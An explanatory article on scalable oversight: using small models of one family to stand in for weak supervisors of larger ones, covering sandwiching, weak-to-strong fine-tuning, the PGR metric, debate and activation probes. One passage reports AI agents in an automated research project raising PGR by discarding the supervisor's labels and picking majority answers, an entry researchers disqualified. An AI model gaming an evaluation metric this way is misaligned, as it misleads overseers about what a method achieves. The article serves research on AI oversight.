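# Using one model family's sizes to simulate weak supervision of stronger AI

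## How a small model stands in for a weak supervisor

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. These are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text from a vast collection of it and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that further training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

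At some point, people may not be able to check a model's work. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example, though by then models were already writing large amounts of code.

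Researchers have proposed various ways for people to supervise AI systems that broadly exceed human abilities, but these methods are hard to test. When Bowman, Hyun and colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* in 2022, no such system existed to test them on. Models have improved enormously since, but testing a method still requires comparing what the supervisor accepted with what was correct. If nobody can check the system's work, there is usually no answer key for that comparison. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a program can verify a proof.

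Researchers simulate weak supervision by choosing a task whose answers they know and a supervisor who does not know them. The supervisor can be a person or, more cheaply, a small language model overseeing a larger one. Using a small model has become common, often with two sizes of one developer's model, but researchers disagree about how far the results apply to people supervising superhuman systems.

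### Sandwiching

The idea started with human supervisors. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested choosing a task at which a model outperforms some people but not others. She called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The less capable group must get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could, without that group's help. In one of her examples, the less capable group cannot program, the model writes short functions, and the more capable group are expert software engineers.

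Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some knowledge or skill needed to do it alone. The model counts as misaligned because it has most of that skill but does not reliably apply it when asked. The experts take no part until the non-experts are satisfied with the model's performance. Then they review it and compare it with a model aligned under their own supervision. If the result falls short, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process. They want a technique that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt with no expert to catch their mistakes, since people overseeing a superhuman system would be in that position.

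In their own simplified experiment, participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read them. People working with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

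These numbers are encouraging, but the study was very small, with four people per task and 100 questions each. Each task originally had five people, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group who did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU) and also outscored the model. This was right given the design, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert. The exclusions also show how narrow the usable range is, since the supervisor must do worse than the model and the experts must do better. Such experts become harder to find with each new generation of models.

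### Replacing the person with a smaller model

Human experiments are also slow. Samuel Bowman, who led that study, estimated in 2022 that setting one up at a useful scale usually takes several weeks, and that even a simple task would take a participant tens of minutes per question. He kept encountering the suggestion that a weaker language model could replace the non-expert, and often found it hard to explain why it shouldn't. He called this substitution "artificial sandwiching".

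He hoped mainly to speed up experiments. Once a basic set-up worked, a new oversight technique would take only hours to try. Researchers also have slightly more tasks to choose from, because they can use any task that a deliberately limited model fails, even if people find it easy. He sketched two experiments. In one, a small dialogue model judges a debate between two larger models over exam questions. In the other, a model that can read only a short passage cross-examines a model that can read the whole document.

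Bowman's chief doubt was whether such a pair would be misaligned in any interesting way. Two sizes of the same chatbot may differ only in ability. The small one's best strategy is then simply to hand over the task and accept the result, and researchers learn little about oversight from an experiment in which blind trust is optimal. They can create a conflict, for instance by telling one debater to defend the wrong answer, but that only helps with adversarial methods. Replacing the person with a small model also gives researchers no practice in running studies with people, or in handling the particular ways in which a model's goals differ from a person's. Bowman kept ordinary sandwiching as his priority and saw the artificial kind as a fast preliminary check.

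A commenter thought the proposal also left out much of the difficulty of supervising a model, which is conveying the specific thing people usually want from it. In a debate over a multiple-choice question, the small model may end up with a better answer, but the large model never has to infer the small model's goal, because the only goal is to pick the right option. The commenter suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and judging the experiment by whether the large model ends up serving that goal. Another commenter suggested chess, with a strong player as an adviser that sometimes recommends a random or subtly losing move, so that the experimenter controls the amount of misalignment. Bowman was unsure whether learning from a noisy adviser is a distinctive alignment problem at all.

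*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the hidden-goal one. Zhou and colleagues compiled detailed requirements for real websites, gave each set to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, and told it to act as a non-expert who wants that site. The simulated user opens with a vague request. A second model, such as GPT-5, asks it questions and writes a requirements document, which is scored by the share of the hidden requirements it meets. Over 37 test cases with GPT-5, a structured series of simple choices scored 0.67, against 0.50 for free conversation. The omission that the commenter pointed out is therefore avoidable. But DeepSeek-R1 is a weak supervisor here because it was instructed to act like one, not because it is small. It has the full list of requirements and plays someone who cannot articulate them. Zhou and colleagues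 checked its behaviour against real users, but it still differs from a supervisor who is actually confused.

Most research that uses small models as supervisors relies on simpler tasks, which have one correct answer and no intent to convey.

### Three training runs and one ratio

For training, the standard design is the one from Burns and colleagues, who did away with the conversation. The weak supervisor contributes a set of labels and nothing more. Take a task such as deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, with a dataset of examples and correct answers. The experiment consists of three runs of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a particular task:

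1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and because it is a small model it gets some of them wrong.

2. They fine-tune a large model on those imperfect labels. This is the strong student, and it sees no correct labels for the task in training.

3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

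All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark with the true answers. This setup corresponds fairly directly to sandwiching. The weak supervisor stands in for the non-experts, the true answers for the experts, and the strong ceiling for the model that experts would have aligned.

The usual summary of the three scores is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

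Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has made up 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

PGR is a ratio, so it should be read alongside the raw scores. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80% also give a PGR of 0.5, but one more point of student accuracy, which could easily be noise, would raise it to 1. In the first example, the same point would raise it by only 0.05. PGR is informative only when the supervision gap, the difference in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises, is reasonably wide.

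The second run trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should do so perfectly, for a PGR of 0. They hoped for a higher PGR because a large model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning starts. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether code follows an instruction. The labels then only need to indicate which part of what the model has already learned is wanted, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. A student outperforming the supervisor whose labels it learned from is called weak-to-strong generalization, and it happened in nearly all of their experiments, though to very different degrees.

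The design is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents search for training methods that raise PGR, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The supervisor has half a billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and the student has four billion. They chose this pair because the gap between the two models was substantial, the small model still did better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The supervisor has to do better than guessing because random labels give the student nothing to generalize from.

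The same project revealed a weakness in PGR, which compares final scores regardless of how the student achieved them. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it dropped the supervisor's labels and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. A high PGR is therefore evidence about weak supervision only if the supervision contributed to the student's score.

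### A weak judge for two strong debaters

In the debate version, the weak model gives a verdict after hearing arguments. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads the exchange and picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can reach the right answer to a question it could not have settled alone. The basic experiment involves no training. Two copies of a strong model are each assigned an answer and argue for a fixed number of rounds, a weaker model chooses, and the researchers compare its choices with the answer key. They also test the judge with no help and in "consultancy", where a single strong model argues for one answer, which in many versions is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues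 (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, write that they replaced sandwiching's weaker group of humans with language models to cut costs and speed up the work. Some experiments make the judge weaker by hiding a text that the debaters can read, while others, including many of those in this study, rely on a difference in ability. In the format that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution and a critic is free to agree with it, so neither model has to defend an answer it would not have given. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used human judges as well as weaker models to judge debates by one strong model.

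### What counts as a family

Any two models of unequal ability can fill the two roles, but researchers often take both from one model family. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) define a family as a collection of models from the same provider that typically share features such as the pre-training method (pre-training is the initial, general training on text) but differ in others such as size. Each of the five families they list is a single generation: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo-2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

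Members of a family in this narrow sense usually have much the same architecture, or network layout, and the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. They learned from much the same text, though not necessarily the same amount of it. Some are "base" models, which have only been pre-trained, while others have been trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Some developers also make the small members from the large ones instead of training each from scratch.

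The models in a family, ordered by size, form a size ladder, with each model a rung. A ladder of five rungs yields ten pairs of a weaker and a stronger model. The rungs should also be all base models or all chat models, so that differences in later training don't confound the comparison of sizes.

Researchers do not always use "family" in the narrow sense. The models in Burns and colleagues' experiments fit that sense, since they belong to what the study calls the GPT-4 family and share GPT-4's general architecture and pre-training data. (The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in that study is a small member of this series, not GPT-2 itself.) Wen and colleagues chose a chat model and a base model from one developer but two generations, Qwen1.5 and Qwen3. Elasky and colleagues describe their choice as stronger debaters with smaller judges from several model families, and their five pairs cover most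 meanings of "family". The solve rates below are the share of problems that each model solves on its own.

| Debater | Judge | What the two have in common | Task | Solve rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | One generation, two sizes | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | One generation, two sizes | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | One developer, two generations | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% |
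| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | One developer, different version and product tier | Grid puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Successive versions of one product | Grid puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% |

The last pair is not obviously a size comparison, since the models' names distinguish a newer release from an older one without indicating parameter counts. Yet its gap in solve rate is more than three times that of the first pair, where the debater has about three and a half times as many parameters as the judge. The tasks differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but a difference in size is clearly a poor guide to the supervision gap, which has to be measured on the task itself. A looser definition of "family" also lets more vary along with ability, because two releases from one developer may differ in training data, tuning and architecture as well as scale, while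 two sizes from one generation differ mainly in scale.

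## The case for one family: a wide gap with much else held fixed

The simplest argument for the method is that it is fast. Bowman expected a study with human participants to take several weeks to set up. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) needed about an hour on eight H100 data-centre graphics processors for one training run on a text-classification task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Finding good settings for each training method took them another day or two. A researcher can therefore often find out within a week whether an idea for a better method has any effect.

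Burns and colleagues add that the design works on any task of interest and with any pair of models, so researchers don't need the most expensive model available. They also expect success to be useful immediately. If GPT-3-level supervision were enough to get GPT-4 to follow instructions, aligning GPT-4 would take much less human work.

Because researchers can pair any two sizes in a family, they can measure how PGR changes with the gap between supervisor and student. They can fix the supervisor and use larger students, or fix the student and use larger supervisors. They need this trend to extrapolate from the pairs they can test to a person supervising a superhuman model. The alignment plan that Burns and colleagues sketch depends on such a gap. They assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, so the gap to bridge might be at most four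 orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of 10,000. It is far from clear that anyone can express the gap between a person and a model in compute, and they list the extrapolation itself as an open problem.

### Seven orders of magnitude

Their own models, all base models from the GPT-4 family, span a wider range than that. Pre-training the largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest.

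Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task:

- **Language.** They took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions, with the two answers about equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. The small model trains on half of a dataset and then labels the other half with probabilities.

- **Chess.** The model reads the moves of a game so far and must produce the best next move. The supervisor learns from 50,000 puzzles and labels another 50,000 for the student.

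- **Reward modelling.** The model predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred, on data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF relies on a reward model of this kind to score answers during training, which makes this the task closest to how developers actually align their models.

The share of the gap that students recovered (PGR) varied a lot between tasks. On language tasks, it was above 20% even when very weak supervisors trained students many orders of magnitude larger, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, which is unsurprising since larger supervisors make fewer mistakes. It also rose with the size of the student, so a wider gap did not reduce the share recovered.

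In chess, by contrast, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, and it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Someone who had tested only one pair of adjacent sizes would have thought chess about as promising as language, which shows the value of testing a whole range of sizes.

Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were close in size. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. That seems right, since reward modelling was the task most like RLHF.

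They did improve results there by training the student to predict the text of the conversations before it saw any weak labels. This training included the answers people disliked and ignored which answer won. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. However, some of those answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have given the student some ability that a weak supervisor lacks.

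### Bootstrapping through the middle rungs

The chess result suggests an obvious remedy. If small steps work and large ones don't, take several small steps. Bootstrapping is an old idea in alignment: people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to help align a somewhat more capable one, and continue upwards. On a size ladder Burns and colleagues could try it directly:

1. The smallest model, trained on correct answers, labels a set of puzzles.

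2. The next model up trains on those labels, then labels a fresh set of puzzles.

3. A third model trains on the new labels and labels another fresh set.

4. The largest model trains on the third model's labels.

Some made-up numbers show why this might work. Suppose four models would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with correct labels. If the largest learns directly from the smallest and recovers a tenth of the 60-point gap, it scores 26%. Suppose instead that each model learns from the next smaller one and recovers half of the gap between that model's score and the score it would itself get with correct labels. The second model then scores 30%, the third 45% and the largest 62.5%. The whole benefit comes from assuming that a short step recovers a much larger share of its gap than a long one.

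That assumption held for chess. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this intuitive, because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap grew, so there was no decline for short steps to prevent.

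Later results on open models are consistent with this, at least for language. Jeon and colleagues put a 3B model (three billion parameters) between supervisor and student in the Llama and Qwen families. In four of their five comparisons on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the bootstrapped student did slightly worse than one trained directly. With Qwen2.5-0.5B supervising Qwen2.5-14B, the pair with the widest gap, the extra step lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 70.0%.

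Bootstrapping might still help if someone removed bad labels at every step. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard labels that are probably wrong, train a student on the rest, and make that student the next teacher. They report that the gains compound along the chain and that the chain outperforms direct training as students get larger.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

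The other main method in Burns and colleagues' study changes the student's training objective rather than the supervisor, which is what bootstrapping changes. This method, the auxiliary confidence loss, gives the student partial credit for sticking to its own answer, to keep it from copying the supervisor's mistakes.

A loss is the quantity that training reduces. Here it has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

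For an example x, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and w(x) is the supervisor's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. The target is the weak label in the left-hand term and h(x), the student's own prediction rounded to yes (1) or no (0), in the right-hand term. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

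In training it works like this:

1. At the start α is 0, so the student simply learns from the weak labels. This tells it what the task is.

2. Over the first fifth of training α rises steadily, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

3. For each batch of examples, the method rounds the student's probabilities at whatever threshold puts half of the batch above it, because half of the answers in these datasets are yes.

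4. The student then trains on both targets at once. Mathematically this is the same as training on one blended target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3, leaning towards no, while the student gives 0.9, which rounds to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would use 0.3 as the target and push the student towards changing its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training lowers the student's probability only slightly and leaves its answer unchanged.

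The method can also reinforce the student's mistakes. If the supervisor correctly gives 0.1 and the student wrongly gives 0.6, the blended target is 0.775 (assuming that 0.6 is above the threshold), so training moves the student further from the correct answer. The loss can help only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

Burns and colleagues' results fit this. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when students were smaller, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR across the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended.

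I give that result a fair amount of weight because they chose the method's settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets, leaving GPT-4 and most of the datasets out of the tuning. But the result covers only yes-or-no questions. The rounding step needs an estimate of how common each answer is, which is practical only when there are few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most pairs but mattered a lot for a few. On some datasets the loss did not help or did harm, notably when supervisor and student were close in size.

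### What a ladder holds fixed

Both methods rely on comparing models of different sizes, so it matters what else differs between those models. The usual claim that a family isolates size is only partly true.

By a common rule of thumb, the compute needed to pre-train a language model is about six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or units of text, it reads. A larger model therefore needs more compute to read the same amount of text, or must read less text to use the same compute. In practice, developers often give larger models at least as much text, so parameters, tokens and compute rise together. Burns and colleagues measure size as a fraction of GPT-4's compute, which combines parameters and text in one number. If the two had grown in equal proportion across their models, the largest would have about 3,200 times as many parameters as the smallest and would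 have read about 3,200 times as much text.

I don't think this matters much for whether weak supervision can work at all. The experiment needs a student that is more able than its supervisor, and the source of that advantage is secondary. It matters more for explaining or extending a trend. A rise in PGR with student size could come from the extra parameters or from the extra training text, and a future model might gain its advantage another way, such as reinforcement learning on problems that no text covers.

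Researchers can separate the two by training their own models. In one set of experiments, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained teachers and students on 50 billion tokens each, whatever their size, so that they differed only in the size of the architecture. During pre-training, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a method called distillation. Smaller teachers still improved larger students on benchmark tasks and at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. But at predicting text like the training data, the 8B student did worse with every smaller teacher than with none. Teachers of the student's own size helped on every measure. So a larger student can learn something from a smaller teacher trained on the same amount of text, though it can evidently learn from a teacher its own size too. Distillation in pre-training is also quite different from fine-tuning on a supervisor's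 labels.

Even with equal token counts, moving the supervisor up one size makes its labels more accurate, narrows its gap with the student and probably makes its mistakes more like the student's. Because these changes happen together, a plot of PGR against supervisor size can't separate their effects. Burns and colleagues also ran tests with artificial labels, in which they held accuracy constant and varied only the kind of mistake. Such tests are the better way to study how the kind of mistake affects PGR.

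The Llama models that Jeon and colleagues use are also less closely matched than the GPT-4 series, since the 1B model comes from release 3.2 and the 8B model from release 3.1. Even so, two models from unrelated developers would usually have less in common, so a single family gives a better-controlled comparison, though an imperfect one. That control comes from shared pre-training data, which is also the main ground for objecting to the method. Burns and colleagues accept that the contents of that data may have made their own results too optimistic.

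### When the gap is narrow

A ladder allows a wide gap, but doesn't guarantee one. When Jeon and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B supervise Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon reviews, the larger model had about eight times as many parameters. The fine-tuned supervisor scored 69.74% and the strong ceiling was 71.33%, which leaves 1.59 points for every method to compete over. These are their results when the supervisor had trained on the same kind of reviews as the student:

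| How the student was trained | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.23% | 31% |
| Bootstrapping through a 3B model | 70.06% | 20% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 70.33% | 37% |
| Three supervisors, learned weights (RAVEN) | 70.44% | 44% |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian combination | 66.29% | −218% |

The last student finished 3.45 points below its supervisors, and −3.45 divided by 1.59 is about −2.17, or −217%. (The published value is −217.89%, presumably from unrounded scores.) Losing 3.45 points is a real failure, but the percentage makes it look catastrophic, mostly because the denominator is small.

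The same study also tested a wider gap, with Qwen2.5-0.5B models supervising Qwen2.5-14B. On reviews from people whose writing the supervisors had not trained on, the Bayesian method left the student 7.27 points below them, more than twice the loss with the narrower gap. But the ceiling was 9.32 points above the supervisors, so PGR was only −78%. Ranking the two failures by PGR would therefore make the smaller loss look worse.

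With a gap of 1.59 points, a one-point change in student accuracy changes PGR by 63 percentage points. The supervisor and ceiling scores also have measurement error. In the Llama experiment, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 0.10 points over three runs, and a ceiling lower by that amount would move the Bayesian student's PGR from about −217% to about −232%.

This affects how to read claims of improvement, because the same gain can look much larger in PGR than in accuracy. The difference of 13 percentage points in PGR between ordinary fine-tuning and RAVEN, the method Jeon and colleagues propose, corresponds to 0.21 points of accuracy. Across their text tasks with unfamiliar data, they report that RAVEN beats the best alternative by 57% in PGR and by 1.4% in accuracy.

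Averaging PGR over tasks makes the problem worse, because one task with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others. In Jeon and colleagues' wider set of model pairs, the Bayesian method averages −337% when GPT-2 supervises Qwen2.5-0.5B. Burns and colleagues use the median over their 22 language tasks, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme values.

### Where the student starts

PGR can also mislead at wide gaps, because it counts all of the student's performance above its supervisor's as recovered, including what the student could already do before it trained on the supervisor's labels.

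Recent work on open ladders shows how large that part can be. Weak-to-strong training is now common enough for *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) to call it a "workhorse", and Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use it in much the original way. They take the smallest model of a family as the teacher and larger ones as students, from 1B to 13B in OLMo2 and from 0.6B to 14B in Qwen3. But they measure recovery from the student's own starting point:

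recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

On five multiple-choice benchmarks, the OLMo2-1B teacher averaged 43.1% and the untrained 13B student 73.8%. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student to 74.7%, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. Recovery is therefore 0.9 of the 7.4 points gained with correct labels, or 12%. The PGR formula gives 83% for the same scores, but the student's PGR was already 81% before any training.

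That comparison is not quite a fair use of PGR, because this teacher had no training on the task, whereas Burns and colleagues fine-tune theirs on correct labels. The 1B model reaches 49.6% with such training. If we use that as the supervisor's score, the untrained student would still have a PGR of 77%.

In the founding study, Burns and colleagues found that some chess students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On seven language tasks, the largest models often came close to fine-tuned accuracy after seeing just five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Some of the largest models' high PGR may therefore reflect abilities that almost any hint about the task would have brought out.

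The choice of baseline also changes which methods look worthwhile. Uzunoğlu and colleagues select labels using a small network trained to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each answer is correct. Trained on the labels the network rates highest, the 13B student reaches 80.9%, and recovery rises from 12% to 96%. Measured as PGR, the change would be from 83% to 99%, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is. The network needs correct answers from a related benchmark (here, MMLU), and it works less well when the form of the task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. People supervising a superhuman model might not have correct answers from a similar enough task.

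On tasks without a single right answer, weak supervision can make the student worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), also from ICML, pairs Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B with Llama3-8B, all already trained to follow instructions. The score is an average win rate on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. When the 7B Qwen model trained directly on the 3B model's answers, its score fell from 35.2 to 23.4, about the 3B model's own score. The Llama student's score fell from 26.5 to 14.1, well below its supervisor's.

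That paper's remedy is to generate better answers from the small model by comparing it before and after an additional round of preference training and favouring words that the training made more likely. With those answers and a further stage of preference training for the student, the scores rose to 52.7 for Qwen and 41.6 for Llama. Other pairings of the same models showed larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size. The closest pairing was a 7B model supervising another 7B model.

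## The case for open weights: seeing what the stronger model knows

When the 7B Qwen model trained on a 3B model's answers, its score fell to about the smaller model's level. The score alone doesn't explain why. Training may have damaged the larger model's ability to write good answers, or it may have left that ability intact and taught the model to imitate its supervisor. Similarly, any student that falls short of its strong ceiling may lack the knowledge the task needs, or it may have the knowledge and give the supervisor's answer anyway.

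These failures call for different remedies: a student that lacks the knowledge has to learn it, and a less capable supervisor is a poor teacher, while a student that already has it only needs a better method of drawing it out. People supervising a superhuman model have to hope that it already has the knowledge, because they can't supply it. The strong ceiling doesn't show which failure occurred, because training on correct labels can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it knew.

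Outputs do provide some evidence. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, both must be wrong on at least 15%. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which suggests that students were copying mistakes. On language tasks, students' accuracy also tended to peak before training ended and then fall. Stopping each student at its peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires an answer key.

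If a student gives right answers halfway through training and wrong ones at the end, it evidently had the knowledge at some point. A student that never gave the right answer might have it too, but its outputs can't show that.

### What a researcher can do with the weights

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Anyone who has the weights can record these activations and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the correct answer, from the activations alone. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the answer, regardless of what the model replied.

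Researchers can also compare activations between two models given the same text, or in one model before and after training. When fine-tuning, they can choose which weights to change, add terms to the loss, stop at any step and repeat the run with a different random seed. If the developer saved checkpoints, which are copies of the student model from different stages of pre-training, researchers can fine-tune each one on the same weak labels.

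Most of this is impossible when a company offers a model only through a chat window or a programming interface. Users send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some companies will fine-tune a model on a customer's data, but they choose the training method and keep the weights. An outsider can still run a debate or test a student's answers after training on weak labels, but can't check whether the student still contains an answer it no longer gives. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment after the company withdraws the model.

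OpenAI could probe its own GPT-4 series, but people outside the company can't, including anyone who wants to check its result. Companies with their own frontier models also see advantages in open ones. Anthropic, for example, uses open-weights models for every project in its Fellows research programme.

### How open the ladders are

"Open" usually means only that the final weights are public. Meta, Alibaba and Google, for example, publish the finished models of their Llama, Qwen and Gemma families but keep the training data private. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Allen Institute for AI also published the training data and many checkpoints for their respective families, Pythia and OLMo. EleutherAI built Pythia for studying how models develop during training.

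Some families also come with ready-made interpretability tools, mostly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to concepts people can recognize. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a similar collection for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

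| Family | Parameters | Weights public | Checkpoints public | Training data public | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | Yes | Yes, 154 per model | Yes | Sparse autoencoders for some sizes |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B to 32B | Yes | Yes | Yes | A tool that traces outputs to training text |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (2024) | 1B to 405B | Yes | No | No | Sparse autoencoders from other groups, mainly for the 8B model |
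| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6B to 235B | Yes | No | No | Sparse autoencoders for several models |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Includes 35B and 122B | Yes | No | No | Sparse autoencoders for several models |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 270M to 27B | Yes | No | No | Sparse autoencoders for five sizes |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 2.3B ("effective") to 31B | Yes | No | No | Google's suites cover Gemma 2 and 3 |

Researchers therefore have to choose between a model with a complete training record and a recent one. Pythia has everything a study of pre-training needs, but it is far weaker than the models people use now. Researchers who use the latest Qwen or Gemma models have to guess what text the supervisor and the student were both trained on.

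Newer model families are also harder to order by size. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 26B-A4B model has 26 billion parameters but activates only 3.8 billion, so it ranks above the 12B model by total size and below it by active size. The smallest model has 5 billion parameters, of which Google counts 2.3 billion as effective, and its attention layers also differ from those of the larger models. The ordinary 12B and 31B models are better matched, though only the 12B of the two accepts audio (Google DeepMind model card).

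Ready-made tools save a lot of work, but their value for supervision is unproven. The Google DeepMind team that released the largest of these suites says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In weak-to-strong experiments, fine-tuning also changes the student's activations, so an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the student less accurately. The studies that follow mostly use plain probes, which are quick to retrain.

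### The correct answer in the final layer

Burns and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a student has knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Their probe was a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability. It read the strong model's final activations, just before the step that produces the output. These are average accuracies over a subset of the language tasks, where guessing scores about 50%:

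| Strong model | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | None | 82% |

The 72% shows that pre-training alone left a good deal of information about the answers in the final layer. But the ten-point gap to full fine-tuning means a simple weighted sum couldn't extract everything the model was able to learn.

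The 78% result is surprising because the weak labels contained the supervisor's mistakes, yet training on them still made the correct answers easier to read from the final layer. This training closed 60% of the gap between the other two results ((78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6). The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Burns and colleagues point to a similar finding in research on misleading cues, where models fine-tuned on biased labels gave biased answers while their activations represented the intended concept well.

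The student's output layer, like the probe, computes a weighted sum of the final activations, so the two differed only in their weights. This is fairly direct evidence that a student's final layer can contain better information than its answers reflect.

The probe result is weaker evidence about supervision, because the probe learned its weights from correct labels, which a person supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. We also can't tell what made the answers easier to read. It may have been the correct information in the weak labels, or just practice on that kind of question. Fine-tuning another copy on random labels would help separate these two explanations, but none of the five training procedures compared does this.

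Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept easier to read, then applying a simple probe-based method. The open problem is how to train that probe without correct labels.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

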